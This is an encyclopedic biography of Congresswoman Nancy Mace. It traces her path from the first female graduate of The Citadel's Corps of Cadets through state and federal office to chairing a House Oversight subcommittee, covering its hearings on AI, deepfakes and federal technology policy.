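# Nancy Mace: from The Citadel to the chair of the House Oversight technology subcommittee

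## The Citadel, business and the South Carolina House, 1996 to 2020

Nancy Mace (born 4 December 1977) is an American Republican politician who has represented South Carolina's 1st congressional district, on the coast around Charleston, in the US House of Representatives since January 2021. Since 2023 she has chaired the House Oversight subcommittee that covers cybersecurity, federal computing and artificial intelligence. She ran for governor in 2026 but lost in the Republican primary, and she will leave Congress on 3 January 2027. Nancy Lacore won the race to succeed her (Lim, 2026, *Navy admiral fired by Hegseth set to replace Nancy Mace in Congress*, *Washington Examiner*).

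In a US primary, voters pick a party's candidate some months before the general election. In South Carolina, a candidate needs more than half of the primary vote to win the nomination outright. Otherwise, the top two meet in a runoff two weeks later. A special election fills a seat that falls vacant mid-term. In the US House, the majority party supplies the chair of every committee and subcommittee, and the minority party's senior member is called the ranking member. A subcommittee chair can call hearings, set their subjects and choose most of the witnesses, but cannot make law alone. A bill has to pass the full House and the Senate, and normally needs the president's signature.

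### How women came to The Citadel

The Citadel is a public military college in Charleston, founded in 1842. Students in its Corps of Cadets live in barracks, wear uniforms and drill, although only about a third of graduates join the armed services. Long before the 1990s, women could study at the college outside the Corps, which admitted only men. Maxine Hudson earned a degree from the graduate programme in 1969.

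In January 1993 the college accepted Shannon Faulkner, a high-school senior, then withdrew the offer when it learned she was a woman. An admissions clerk had mistaken her for a man, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *In a male bastion, a woman succeeds*, published on the eve of Mace's graduation. Faulkner sued under the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. According to The Citadel's library, federal judge Weston Houck ruled for her in July 1994, and an appeals court upheld his ruling in April 1995. Meanwhile, she attended classes as a civilian. She joined the Corps of Cadets on 15 August 1995 and resigned a week later, citing exhaustion and complaining of maltreatment.

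Other women kept the lawsuit going, but the Supreme Court decided a similar case from Virginia first. The federal government had sued the Virginia Military Institute (VMI), the only other state college of the kind, in 1990. VMI trained its cadets through physical hardship, constant stress and a lack of privacy, which it called the adversative method. Virginia argued that admitting women would destroy the method, and that an all-male college added to the variety of public education in the state. On 26 June 1996 the court rejected both arguments by seven votes to one. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote in *United States v. Virginia et al* (1996) that a state that treats the sexes differently must offer an "exceedingly persuasive justification". This must be the state's real reason, not one its lawyers thought of later, and it may not rest on generalisations about what most women are like. Both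 sides agreed that some women could meet VMI's physical standards, which left Virginia little ground for excluding all women. The state had also set up a separate leadership programme at a private women's college, but it had no barracks or adversative training, and Ginsburg called it a "pale shadow" of VMI.

The Citadel's defenders had been making the same argument about variety. Two days after that ruling, the college's governing board voted to open the Corps to women without waiting for a ruling in its own case. Four women enrolled on 24 August 1996: Mace, Petra Lovetinska, Jeanie Mentavlos and Kim Messer.

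Mentavlos and Messer left after one semester. They said that upperclassmen had set their clothes on fire, put cleanser on their heads, made them drink tea until they were ill, and shoved and kicked them in a closet. Fifteen men faced discipline, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Citadel Punishes 10 in Hazing of Female Cadets*, from March 1997. The college dismissed one and gave nine others lesser punishments of up to 120 hours of marching with an unloaded rifle. It cleared one, three had already left, and one had been punished earlier. The interim president, Clifton Poole, said, "The college made mistakes and individuals broke rules." Both women sued. By May 1999, one had settled for roughly $33,000 and the other was still seeking $4 million.

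In May 1997 Judge Houck approved a plan that the college and the government had negotiated. The consent order, the Department of Justice's *United States & Mellette v. Jones*, required the college to put at least eight more officers with experience of mixed units into the barracks by the autumn, appoint an assistant commandant to oversee the women's integration, train cadets and staff about sexual harassment, and fit latches inside the doors of women's rooms. Mace spent her second and third years at the college under this plan.

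### Graduation and *In the Company of Men*

Mace graduated on 8 May 1999, the first woman to complete the Corps of Cadets programme. Hudson and other women had already taken degrees outside the Corps, the first of them thirty years earlier, so the many press reports that call Mace the first woman to graduate from The Citadel are wrong. Faulkner was the first woman to join the Corps. Lovetinska, the other woman who stayed, graduated a year after Mace.

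Mace finished her degree in three years instead of the usual four by transferring credits from Trident Technical College in Charleston and taking a heavy course load. The congressional directory text in Voteview's *MACE, Nancy (1977-)* records that she finished high school in 1995 and attended Trident. She graduated magna cum laude in business administration. Some of her classmates resented that she finished early. Reed Wilson, the highest-ranking cadet, told the *Monitor* that he respected her record but was "indifferent" to her personally.

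Her father, Emory Mace, handed her the diploma. A retired Army brigadier general and 1963 Citadel graduate, he became commandant of cadets, the officer in charge of the Corps's military training and discipline, in 1997, during his daughter's second semester, so his post cannot explain her admission. Whether it helped her afterwards is harder to establish, because the evidence comes from the family. "She's done it all on her own with no help from daddy," he said in CBS News' *A Woman Storms The Citadel* (1999), an Associated Press report from graduation day, adding that he had tried not to associate with her. She thought the appointment made things worse, and wrote that she was now also hazed "for being my father's daughter."

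That line comes from her memoir, *In the Company of Men: A Woman at The Citadel*, which Simon & Schuster published in November 2001. Mace wrote it with Mary Jane Ross, using the journals she had kept as a cadet, and the publisher sold it mainly to teenagers. Most of it covers her first year, including Hell Night, when upperclassmen scream orders in the dark at the new cadets, known as "knobs" for their cropped hair. She writes that an alumnus who smelled of drink wiped his muddy soles on her polished shoes at football games and told her she was ruining his school, and that women shouted obscenities at her as they walked beside her unit to the stadium.

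The Publishers Weekly reviewer of Mace's memoir, *In the Company of Men* (2001), found the events more compelling than the prose. The reviewer noted that Mace attributed much of her rough treatment to the system every first-year cadet went through, but that she said some upperclassmen singled her out because she was a woman. Pat Conroy, who drew on his own years at the college for his novel *The Lords of Discipline*, called the book "a love letter to her college". The book has little about Mentavlos and Messer. Mace explained in the Los Angeles Times article *Female Citadel Graduate Recounts Tough Times* that she had been in a different company from the other women and had wanted to blend in.

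Mace's memoir is the only source for the scene with the alumnus, but reporters described the general hostility while she was still a cadet, including the hissing and the classroom seats around her that were always the last to fill. Minnesota Daily's *New charges shadow Citadel* reported in 1997 that she had made no complaint of hazing at the end of her first year. That does not contradict the book, because she regarded much of the treatment as normal for a knob.

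When Nancy Mace graduated, the Corps had about 40 women among some 1,600 cadets. Emory Mace stayed as commandant until 2005, and the South Carolina Department of Veterans' Affairs (2026) credits him with banning physical contact with first-year cadets and shortening the military orientation period. It says 95 women graduated from the Corps during his tenure. When his daughter returned as commencement speaker in May 2024, 57 of the 471 graduating cadets were women, according to The Citadel's *The Road Nancy Paved* (2024).

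### Consulting, public relations and FITSNews

Mace went into business consulting after college. Vote Smart, which compiles biographies of candidates, lists her as a management consultant at Accenture from 1999 to 2001. Press reports from 1999 and 2001 broadly support this but don't name her employer. The Associated Press reported in 1999 that she was taking a job with a consulting firm in Charlotte, North Carolina. The *Los Angeles Times* reported in late 2001 that she had recently resigned from consulting and was working as a substitute teacher near Fort Benning, Georgia. She told the paper that she enjoyed "speaking and public relations and writing". In 2004 she earned a master's degree in journalism and mass communication at the University of Georgia.

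Mace next worked in marketing, at Freebairn & Company until 2006 and at Arketi Group until 2008. She then founded the Mace Group, a public relations and consulting firm. From 2014 she sold commercial property with Keller Williams.

How much of this work involved technology is of some interest given her later role in Congress, but the evidence comes largely from biographies that read as if her own office had supplied them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Nancy Mace* says she started out in "corporate technology consulting", presumably the Accenture job. The American Flood Coalition's *Rep. Nancy Mace* describes the Mace Group as a "boutique technology, marketing, and public relations firm" whose clients included publicly traded companies and politicians such as Tim Scott and Mick Mulvaney, both then in the US House. Vote Smart lists the same firm under public relations and marketing only.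 Her degrees are in business and journalism, and the most specific description of her technical work concerns a website.

The website was FITSNews, a South Carolina site that mixed political scoops with gossip. Will Folks, a former spokesman for Governor Mark Sanford, founded it in 2006. Mace began working for it in 2007 and became a co-owner. According to a May 2013 statement, which a reader copied into the comments on FITSNews (2013), she was in charge of advertising, marketing, search engine optimisation and "other technical tasks", including a recent redesign, and was negotiating to sell her share. She sold it that year, before running for the US Senate.

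Her opponents focused more on what the site had published. In 2010 Folks had used it to make a claim about his relations with Nikki Haley, then a candidate for governor, which Haley denied. A columnist in the Charleston City Paper argued in 2013 that Mace had "presided over" the site in its most notorious days and owed voters an account of her part in it. FITSNews' *Lee Bright Bashes Nancy Mace* (2013) reported that state senator Lee Bright, another Senate candidate, also attacked her over the connection. The site said then and later that she never had anything to do with its editorial side. Nobody seems to have produced evidence against that, but the denial comes from Folks and his own publication, and an owner shares in the income from what a site publishes whether or not she edits it.

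### From the Senate primary to the state House

The 2014 race was a challenge to Lindsey Graham, the sitting Republican senator, whom several candidates accused of being too moderate. Mace had volunteered for Ron Paul's presidential campaign in 2012, and her allies included Tom Davis, a state senator popular with the Tea Party, the anti-tax movement on the Republican right. She announced her candidacy in August 2013. In the primary of 10 June 2014 she came fifth:

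| Candidate | Share of the vote |
|---|---|
| Lindsey Graham | 56.4% |
| Lee Bright | 15.4% |
| Richard Cash | 8.3% |
| Det Bowers | 7.3% |
| Nancy Mace | 6.2% |

Graham's majority spared him a runoff.

She returned to politics as coalitions director and field director for Donald Trump's first presidential campaign. The directory text confirms only that she was a "presidential campaign aide". Elevate PAC, a political committee, claims in its profile *Nancy Mace (SC-01)* that she worked in seven states during the 2016 primaries and played a "pivotal role" in South Carolina's.

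In September 2017 Jimmy Merrill, a former majority leader who had represented District 99 in the South Carolina House for more than fifteen years, resigned after an indictment and a plea deal over ethics violations. The district included Hanahan, Daniel Island and part of Mount Pleasant, all near Charleston. Mace ran in the special election to replace him. She won 49.4% of the vote in the Republican primary on 14 November, 13 votes short of winning the nomination outright. Two weeks later she beat Mark Smith, a Mount Pleasant town councilman, by 63% to 37% in the runoff.

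FITSNews, which covered the contest, disclosed in *Nancy Mace Trumps Twitter Trolls* that Mace was a former co-owner of the site, then told readers, "We know her, like her". It also ran a critical report on Smith's funeral business.

Mace won the general election on 16 January 2018, defeating the Democrat Cindy Boatwright by 2,071 votes to 1,587, and took office a week later. That November she won a full term against the Democrat Jen Gibson.

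Mace's best-known act as a state legislator came in 2019, when the House debated a ban on abortion after about six weeks of pregnancy. She opposed abortion but held that government had no right to deny it to victims of rape or incest, and she pressed for exceptions in both cases. In a floor speech, she said she had been raped at sixteen. The House passed the bill with the exceptions, but that vote alone did not make them law.

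Mace had campaigned for Trump, but she opposed his plan to offer oil leases off South Carolina's beaches and co-sponsored a state bill against drilling there. The Conservation Voters of South Carolina gave her a 100% rating for her votes on drilling and seismic testing. She also kept her standing with fiscal conservatives, and in 2019 she received an award from the state branch of the Club for Growth, which campaigns for lower taxes and spending.

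Mace's clearest legislative success was a prison reform bill she wrote that ended the shackling of pregnant prisoners. Governor Henry McMaster signed it in May 2020, weeks before she won the Republican primary for Congress.

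## Election to Congress and standing in her party, 2020 to 2024

### The 2020 race

The 1st district elected a Republican in every general election from 1980 to 2016. In 2018 Joe Cunningham, a Democrat, won it with 50.7% of the vote, two years after Trump carried the district by 13 points. Mace announced in June 2019 that she would try to win it back for the Republicans.

Her main rivals for the nomination were Kathy Landing, a Mount Pleasant councilwoman, and Chris Cox, the founder of Bikers for Trump. Mace also ran as a Trump supporter. In one advertisement, her campaign promised that she would help the president look after veterans and showed Vice President Mike Pence praising her. She won the primary on 9 June 2020 with 57.5% of the vote, enough to avoid a runoff.

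Mace campaigned against Cunningham on a promise to ban offshore drilling and revive the economy of the Lowcountry, the coastal region around Charleston. Cunningham also opposed drilling, so the issue did little to separate them. She attacked him harder over the Marine Corps, claiming changes he supported would close its recruit depot at Parris Island.

Mace beat Cunningham with 50.6% of the vote, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Alexander v. South Carolina State Conference of the NAACP* (2024), a ruling on the district's boundaries. Her lead was about 5,400 votes. Some accounts, including Howe (2024), in *Court rules for South Carolina Republicans in dispute over congressional map*, put the margin below 1%, but a 50.6% share implies a margin of at least 1.2 percentage points.

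The victory made her the first Republican woman elected to Congress from South Carolina. Democratic women had been elected earlier, including Clara Gooding McMillan, who won this same district in a 1939 special election after her husband, the sitting congressman, died, and Liz Patterson, who represented another part of the state for three terms from 1987. Baehr (2025), in *Nancy Mace dismisses 'burner' account allegations as 'bitter exes' tale*, incorrectly calls Mace the first woman elected to represent Charleston in Congress, since McMillan was elected before her.

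### Trump, the Capitol attack and the 2022 primary

Mace took office on 3 January 2021. Three days later Congress met to count the states' electoral votes for president, normally a formality. Many House Republicans planned to object to votes from states that Joe Biden had won, but Mace and six other Republicans signed a letter refusing to join them. The letter gave some credence to Trump's allegations of fraud but argued that Congress had no authority to influence the outcome, so Mace could sign it without saying that the allegations were false. The mood in Washington worried her enough that she sent her children home to South Carolina before the vote.

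When Trump's supporters attacked the Capitol on 6 January, Mace pleaded with him on television to condemn the violence from the office where she was locked down. She was among the first Republicans to denounce him for stirring up the riot. A week later the House impeached him, with ten Republicans voting in favor. Mace voted against impeachment, saying the House had not followed due process.

Her vote did not satisfy Trump, who endorsed her challenger Katie Arrington in the 2022 primary. Arrington, a former state legislator, had lost the 2018 general election to Cunningham. Former governor Nikki Haley supported Mace, who won the primary by about 53% to 45%. That November Mace beat the Democrat Annie Andrews by 14 points.

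Mace then moved back towards Trump. She defended him in 2023 after prosecutors charged him with mishandling classified documents, and in 2024 she endorsed him for president over Haley, who had supported her two years earlier. Trump endorsed Mace for re-election that spring, but he backed one of her rivals for governor in 2026.

### The dispute over the district's boundaries

The state legislature redrew Mace's district between her first and second elections. The 2020 census showed that District 1 had 87,689 too many people and that neighbouring District 6, which the Democrat Jim Clyburn had represented since 1993, had 84,741 too few. The Republican majority could have fixed this by moving about 88,000 people from District 1 to District 6, but it said openly that it also wanted to make District 1 safer for Republicans after a Democrat won the seat in 2018.

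The new map, which became law in January 2022, put all of Beaufort and Berkeley counties into District 1, along with more of Dorchester County. Those areas leaned Republican, but adding them made the district even more overpopulated. To compensate, Will Roberts, the Senate staff member who drew the map, moved some Charleston County precincts into District 6. In all, the map moved about 140,000 people out of District 1, including 30,243 of the 48,706 Black residents (62%) in its part of Charleston County.

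The South Carolina branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, challenged the map in court along with Taiwan Scott, a Black voter in the district. Since 2019 federal courts have refused to hear complaints that a legislature drew a map to help one party. A map can still violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection if race was the main reason for moving voters. The courts therefore had to decide whether the legislature had moved these people because they were Black or because they were likely to vote for Democrats. The two motives are hard to separate in South Carolina, where at least 90% of Black voters supported Biden in 2020.

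In January 2023 three federal judges ruled for the challengers. Their *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (U.S. District Court for the District of South Carolina, 2023) called the changes in Charleston County a "stark racial gerrymander". Partisan analyses from both sides had indicated that the district would lean Republican if about 17% of its people were Black and be a toss-up at around 20%. The judges concluded that the mapmakers had used 17% as a target. After the moves, the Black share of the population was 17.8%, exactly what it had been before, and the judges did not believe this was a coincidence. Roberts had moved ten of the eleven Charleston County precincts with at least 1,000 Black residents. He testified that he had relied entirely on partisan data, but he knew the racial make-up of the state's precincts well enough to recite figures from memory.

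Expert witnesses supported the challengers. Kosuke Imai, a statistician at Harvard, generated 10,000 statewide maps by computer without using race, and none gave District 1 a smaller Black share of the voting-age population than the real map did. Jordan Ragusa, a political scientist at the College of Charleston, found that a precinct's racial make-up predicted its removal from the district better than its party preference did.

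Mace supported the state in the case, though she was not a party to it. Mace, Wilson and colleagues (2023), a brief from the state's six Republican House members, urged the Supreme Court to reverse the ruling. The Court did so on 23 May 2024, by six votes to three. Justice Samuel Alito wrote for the majority that courts must presume a legislature acted in good faith, so if politics could explain the lines as well as race could, the challengers lose. The precincts that left the district had voted 58.8% Democratic, which fitted the legislature's stated aim. Alito also asked why Roberts would have used race as a stand-in for party when he had detailed voting data. He faulted Imai for leaving politics out of the simulations, and Ragusa for ignoring whether a precinct could stay in the district without breaking it up or making it less compact. Above all, the challengers had not produced a map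 that was equally favourable to Republicans but kept more Black voters in District 1, which Alito treated as a sign that they couldn't.

Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the three dissenters, said the majority should have accepted the trial judges' findings as long as they were plausible, especially on which witnesses to believe. She called the demand for an alternative map a newly invented rule of evidence. Her objection matters beyond South Carolina because a legislature that sorts voters by race can now defend itself by saying it was thinking about party. The majority worried instead that, where race and party go together, challengers could turn any complaint about partisan lines into one about race.

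Mace said the ruling confirmed what people in her state already knew, that "the line wasn't based on race", as Sherman (2024) reported in *Supreme Court finds no bias against Black voters in a South Carolina*. Scott said the outcome made it seem "as if we don't matter". The justices sent a separate claim, that the map deliberately diluted Black votes, back to the lower court. The ruling did not affect the 2024 election, because the trial judges had already allowed the state to use the map that year since the primaries were too close for a new one.

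Mace's lead grew by nearly 13 points between 2020 and 2022. By the state's projection, the new map raised the Republican share of the vote by 1.36 points, to 54.39%, which adds about 2.7 points to the margin in a two-candidate race. Most of the growth in her lead must therefore have come from other things, such as her incumbency and a better year for Republicans nationally.

### The vote to remove McCarthy

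Mace had been an ally of Kevin McCarthy, the Republican who became Speaker of the House in January 2023. On 2 October that year, the House passed her bill on hiring cybersecurity staff for the federal government. The next day she voted to remove McCarthy as Speaker. Only eight Republicans did so, but the party's majority was so small that their votes and the Democrats' were enough to remove him.

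Mace said McCarthy had broken promises to advance her proposals on the backlog of untested rape kits, access to birth control, a balanced budget amendment and an alert system for mass shootings. McCarthy denied it. Mace later called him a loser and said she had never liked him, which puzzled Republicans in her district who had seen them work together.

Former staff offered a different explanation. In Washingtonian's *Inside Nancy Mace's Apparently Bottomless Quest for Attention* (2024), one said Mace had seen the publicity that Matt Gaetz, the Florida Republican who led the revolt, was getting and "decided to join". Another said the vote destroyed the office's ability to work with other members on legislation. The aides were unnamed and could only infer her motives. Her behaviour afterwards kept her in the news. She came to the Capitol wearing a red letter "A", a reference to *The Scarlet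 Letter*, to protest at the criticism of her. She then opposed Steve Scalise's bid to succeed McCarthy and revived an old allegation that he had spoken at a white-supremacist conference.

Mace kept her seat after the vote. She won the June 2024 primary with about 57%, well ahead of Catherine Templeton, a former state official. In November she beat the Democrat Michael B. Moore by about 58% to 42%.

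### Former aides' accounts of her office

The best evidence that Mace put publicity first is a staff handbook, reportedly written by Mace herself, that The Daily Beast obtained in 2023. Her communications staff were expected to book her on national television one to three times a day, for at least nine appearances a week, and on local television at least six times a week. They were also expected to issue at least one press release a day. The handbook's legislative targets were 25 new bills a year, and 10 passed by the House. Passing 10 was unrealistic for a junior member. In her first three years, one of her bills became law, which renamed a post office on Hilton Head Island.

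In a strategy memo she wrote in 2021, shortly after the attack on the Capitol, Mace called herself "NATIONAL NANCY", according to The Daily Beast's *Nancy Mace's Bizarre Jan. 6 Plan*. Two former aides also said that on the day of the attack she had begged to leave her office so that rioters would punch her in the face. They believed she wanted to be on the news. Both aides were anonymous, and their word is the only evidence for that story.

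By February 2024, all nine people who had worked in Mace's Washington office at the start of November had left. The Daily Beast's *A Major Sign of Trouble in Nancy Mace's Office* identified several of them, including her legislative director and communications director. Eight had resigned, and Mace had fired the ninth, her chief of staff Dan Hanlon, who later filed to run against her. Casey Burgat, who studies congressional staffing at George Washington University, called the turnover "ridiculously high".

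The reasons for the turnover are less certain than the numbers. Unnamed former employees said Mace was abusive, contacted them day and night, and expected an answer within eight minutes. One recalled a call near midnight on Christmas Eve to ask why Mace wasn't on television more. Lori Khatod, the new chief of staff, didn't dispute the turnover but called it a "non-issue", adding, "New coach, new team in the DC office." When Washingtonian asked about similar complaints, a spokesperson declined to discuss what she called opinions and pointed to Mace's legislative record.

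Mace later accused departed staff of mismanaging $1 million, hacking her phone, forging her signature and deleting files, according to Political Wire's *Nancy Mace Claims Ex Staffers Sabotaged Her Office* (2024), which quotes her interview with the Daily Mail. She also said one of them had put electronic devices under water to stop her from recovering their contents. Her claims in that account rest on her own word, and many of the complaints against her likewise rest on the word of former staff.

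In May 2025 Wired reported that Mace had used anonymous "burner" accounts to follow what people said about her online and improve her image. An unnamed former aide said that staff had to create such accounts and post replies "saying things that weren't true". Wesley Donehue, her former political strategist, had testified under oath in a deposition that she set up burner accounts on Twitter and programmed bots for fun.

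Mace dismissed the report as the work of "bitter exes" and said she posted from her real account, under her own name. Her complaint about anonymous sources doesn't address Donehue's testimony. Sydney Long, her communications director at the time, told the Washington Examiner (*Nancy Mace deployed burner accounts to counter online criticism, staffers claim*, 2025) that nobody had ever asked her to make a burner account, but Long could speak only for herself. Long also confirmed that Mace had taught herself to code in college. One of the former aides who spoke to Wired had never seen Mace code, but said she talked about technology a lot.

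## Chairing the technology subcommittee, 2023 and 2024

On 31 January 2023 James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who had just become chair of the Oversight Committee, announced he was splitting its Government Operations subcommittee in two. One subcommittee would keep government operations and the federal workforce, while the new Subcommittee on Cybersecurity, Information Technology, and Government Innovation would cover the computer systems agencies buy and run, threats to their security, and new technology. Comer chose Mace, who was starting her second term, to chair the new subcommittee. The next day, she said she would study AI, quantum computing and blockchain along with the protection of data and infrastructure, according to Burgan, a reporter at the federal technology news site MeriTalk.

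Mace had already worked on technology legislation with two Democrats, Ro Khanna and Gerald Connolly. In 2022 the three introduced a bill, which became law, to encourage agencies to adopt encryption that quantum computers cannot break. Khanna was the lead sponsor. Both men joined the new subcommittee, Connolly as ranking member. It began with eight Republicans and six Democrats. The Republicans included Marjorie Taylor Greene and Anna Paulina Luna, as well as William Timmons, who has a master's degree in cybersecurity, and Eric Burlison, who had worked in healthcare computing for twenty years.

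Connolly opened the first hearing by thanking Mace for consulting him on the agenda. She replied that cybersecurity was one of the few subjects on which Congress could be "bipartisan and not crazy". But by November he was complaining that she had held no hearing on the scorecard that grades agencies on how they manage information technology. The committee had held 15 such hearings, and he credited the work with saving $25 billion.

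### An opening statement by ChatGPT

The subcommittee first met on 8 March 2023, four hours after the Senate's first AI hearing of that Congress. Mace read out a statement on the promise and dangers of AI, then said that ChatGPT had written "every single word up until this sentence", according to the hearing transcript, *Advances in AI* (House Oversight Committee, 2023). That was very nearly true, though she seems to have improvised a little. The prepared text in *Mace Delivers Opening Statement Written by ChatGPT at AI Hearing* (House Oversight Committee, 2023) lacks a few phrases she spoke, such as one about working with colleagues "on both sides of the aisle".

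Because a chatbot wrote the statement, it is poor evidence of what Mace thought. The statement called for guidelines on AI development and "a clear legal framework to hold companies accountable". A year later, Mace argued that existing law already covered most uses of AI. It would be unfair to call that a reversal, although the committee's press release did list the legal framework among the things she had "highlighted".

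Mace asked Eric Schmidt, the former Google executive, how to make AI safe without stifling innovation. She asked Aleksander Mądry, a computer scientist at MIT, whether AI could endanger humanity's existence or whether that was science fiction. Neither man was worried about machines like those in *The Terminator*. When Schmidt said that nobody was building them, Mace replied, "Not yet." Mądry feared that companies would chase profit and users as they had with social media, and that children would trust ChatGPT instead of learning to reason. He wanted the government to start by questioning the companies, because rushed rules might be bad and still come too late. Schmidt's main concern was that the United States should stay ahead of China. Scott Crowder of IBM asked for more federal money for quantum computing.

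The question in the hearing's title was whether the country was ready for a technological revolution. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research group, said it was not, because it lacked the necessary laws, public education and government expertise. Mace agreed in her closing remarks that "we" were not ready, and predicted that AI would be programming AI within five years.

### Late guidance and the federal workforce

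Hickok had also urged the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to finish its long-delayed rules on how agencies use AI. Mace took up the delay at her next AI hearing, on 14 September 2023. By then, neither OMB nor the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) had finished the work required by the AI in Government Act, which Congress had passed in December 2020. The act gave OMB nine months to issue guidance on buying and using AI, and gave OPM 18 months to assess how many staff with AI skills agencies had and how many they needed.

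The witnesses were Arati Prabhakar, the White House science director, Craig Martell of the Defense Department and Eric Hysen of the Department of Homeland Security. The House Oversight Committee's *Hearing Wrap Up* (2023) quotes Prabhakar telling Mace that OMB was working on the guidance "in a very focused manner", and Mace replying, "Two years late?" In her opening statement, Mace had said the delay was more than two years. The guidance was due nine months after late December 2020, in late September 2021, so it was only a few days short of two years late.

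In her prepared remarks (House Oversight Committee, *Mace*, 2023), Mace cited a Stanford paper that found many agencies had not published the lists of AI uses that an earlier executive order required. Homeland Security had left an important facial recognition system off its list. She also cited an estimate that AI would affect the work of 130,000 federal employees, including 20,000 tax examiners and agents, and used it to question hiring tens of thousands more IRS staff. MeriTalk reported that Connolly agreed Congress had to hold agencies to account but praised the Biden administration's steps towards openness about AI.

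OMB published draft guidance on 1 November and the final version the following March. President Biden's AI order of 30 October had set a deadline for it, so Mace's hearing probably did little to speed it up.

OPM was slower. At a hearing on the AI workforce on 17 January 2024, Mace said the agency had neither identified the gaps in AI talent nor created a new category of AI jobs. According to MeriTalk, it had produced a list of the skills such jobs require, about a year late, but had not counted the employees in those jobs or forecast how many more agencies would need. Two witnesses thought the shortage began with education and training. William Scherlis of Carnegie Mellon University argued for training that does not lead to a degree. Costis Toregas of George Washington University said the country lacked people to teach the subject and would "lose the battle 10 years from now" without them.

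Mace had already written a bill to limit degree requirements for federal cybersecurity jobs, the Modernizing the Acquisition of Cybersecurity Experts (MACE) Act, H.R. 4502. It would have barred agencies from requiring a degree unless the law where the job was located required one, and let them consider a candidate's education only if it bore directly on the skills needed. The House passed the bill on 2 October 2023, the day before her vote against McCarthy, but the Senate never did.

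Mace's companion bill, the AI Training Expansion Act (H.R. 4503), would have extended AI training to managers, supervisors and staff who work with data and technology. A 2022 law had set up the training for officials who buy technology for the government. The Oversight Committee approved the bill in July 2023, but it never passed the House.

### Deepfakes and H.R. 7567

In October 2023, boys at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, circulated AI-made pornographic images of girls at the school. Mace held a hearing on deepfakes on 8 November. She began with a technical remedy, voluntary standards under which a file carries a record of its origin and any alterations. Mounir Ibrahim, whose company Truepic sells such technology, said it also helps against the "liar's dividend", the advantage guilty people gain when the public will believe that real footage is fake.

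The other witnesses doubted that labels would help the girls in Westfield. Sam Gregory, who runs the human rights group WITNESS, said that with sexual deepfakes it often doesn't matter whether the image is real, because the harm comes in other ways. David Doermann, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, said that people who make malicious fakes will not obey a rule to label them. Mace pointed out that the federal statute on intimate images, 15 U.S.C. 6851, only allowed victims to sue, and only over real images. When Timmons asked whether a victim of a deepfake might use it anyway, the law professor Spencer Overton said there was an argument, but he was not sure it would "hold water". The House Oversight Committee's *Advances in Deepfake Technology* (2024) records the discussion.

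On 6 March 2024 Mace introduced H.R. 7567, the *Protect Victims of Digital Exploitation and Manipulation Act of 2024* (U.S. Congress, 2024). The bill would have made it a federal crime to "knowingly or recklessly" produce or distribute a digital forgery of an intimate image of an identifiable person without that person's consent. The maximum sentence would have been five years, according to AGORA's database of AI laws. Companies that merely carried the material would have been exempt unless they acted recklessly.

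The bill covered making an image as well as sharing it. The Office of Rep. Nancy Mace's *Mace Introduces Bill Aimed to Combat the Growing Threat of Deepfake Pornography* (2024) lists exceptions for good-faith disclosures to police, in court, in medicine and in reporting unlawful content, but none for satire. Connolly had raised that difficulty in November, when he asked about an AI cartoon of a politician as the emperor with no clothes. The First Amendment protects a good deal of ridicule of public officials, so a court might well have had to decide how far the bill could reach.

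Six days after introducing it, Mace held her second deepfake hearing. The House Oversight Committee's *Addressing Real Harm Done by Deepfakes* (2024) records testimony from Dorota Mani, the mother of one of the Westfield girls. MeriTalk reported that John Shehan of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children said his organisation had received 4,700 reports in 2023 of sexually exploitative material involving generative AI. Mace said her own recent experiences had taught her how poor the law was on recording people without their consent. She said she would also introduce a bill to make voyeurism a federal crime, and that she had cosponsored Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's bill to let victims of deepfakes sue.

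Connolly also wanted a new law, but he backed a bill by Joe Morelle, a New York Democrat. He accused Republicans of obstructing research that might help. Two weeks earlier, Jim Jordan, the chair of the House Judiciary Committee, had subpoenaed the National Science Foundation over its projects to detect deepfakes.

Mace's bill also went to Jordan's committee. It had three cosponsors, the Republicans Luna, Matt Gaetz and Bob Good. ProPublica's *H.R.7567* shows no action after the bill's referral on the day she introduced it, and it died when the Congress ended in January 2025. Mace reintroduced it later that year. Her office's *Rep. Nancy Mace Files Bill To Crack Down On Revenge Porn* (2025) notes that Trump signed a different bill on the subject, the Take It Down Act, in May.

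### The case against the 2023 AI order

Biden's order gave agencies well over a hundred tasks, most of them about the government's own use of AI or particular risks. Its most contested part, section 4.2, used the Defense Production Act to make private companies developing the most powerful models report their plans, security measures and safety test results to the Commerce Department. The requirement covered companies that had built, or intended to build, a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations.

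Mace was fairly mild about the order at first. At a hearing on 6 December 2023, she noted the "extraordinary emergency powers" it invoked, but said it mostly dealt with specific, high-risk uses of AI "as opposed to regulating the technology itself", which she called a critical distinction. Her main doubt, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Mace Opens Hearing on White House Policy on AI* (2023), was whether agencies would meet their deadlines. She said nobody could yet judge the order's impact.

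Mace had made up her mind by the next hearing on the subject, which was held on 21 March 2024 and titled "White House Overreach on AI". By then the Commerce Department had begun to carry out the order, and the attorneys general of twenty states, including South Carolina, had written to the department to dispute its authority.

Mace argued that laws against discrimination and consumer fraud already apply to AI, and that unnecessary new rules could delay life-saving inventions. She said Congress should "first do no harm" and legislate only where existing law left a gap, as she had tried to do with her deepfake bill. In her view, Congress had not authorised the administration to regulate AI differently from other technologies, and the Defense Production Act, which lets a president secure the supply of critical goods in a war or emergency, was no substitute for that authorisation. She argued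 that the country was not at war, and that if AI was an emergency it was a permanent one, so the powers would never expire. In her prepared remarks, the House Oversight Committee's *Mace Opens Second Hearing on White House Overreach on AI* (2024), she left it to the attorneys general to say that the reporting rules lacked legal authority, but at the hearing she herself called them "quite frankly, illegal".

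She also raised the practical objection that the reports would gather the secrets of every leading AI company in one place. John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution had warned that this would amount to a target list for foreign hackers, and hackers had broken into the Commerce Secretary's email the year before. Developers might also move abroad rather than hand over their data, which would help China. But Mace supported parts of the order, particularly its measures to recruit AI specialists and make it easier for agencies to buy from private firms.

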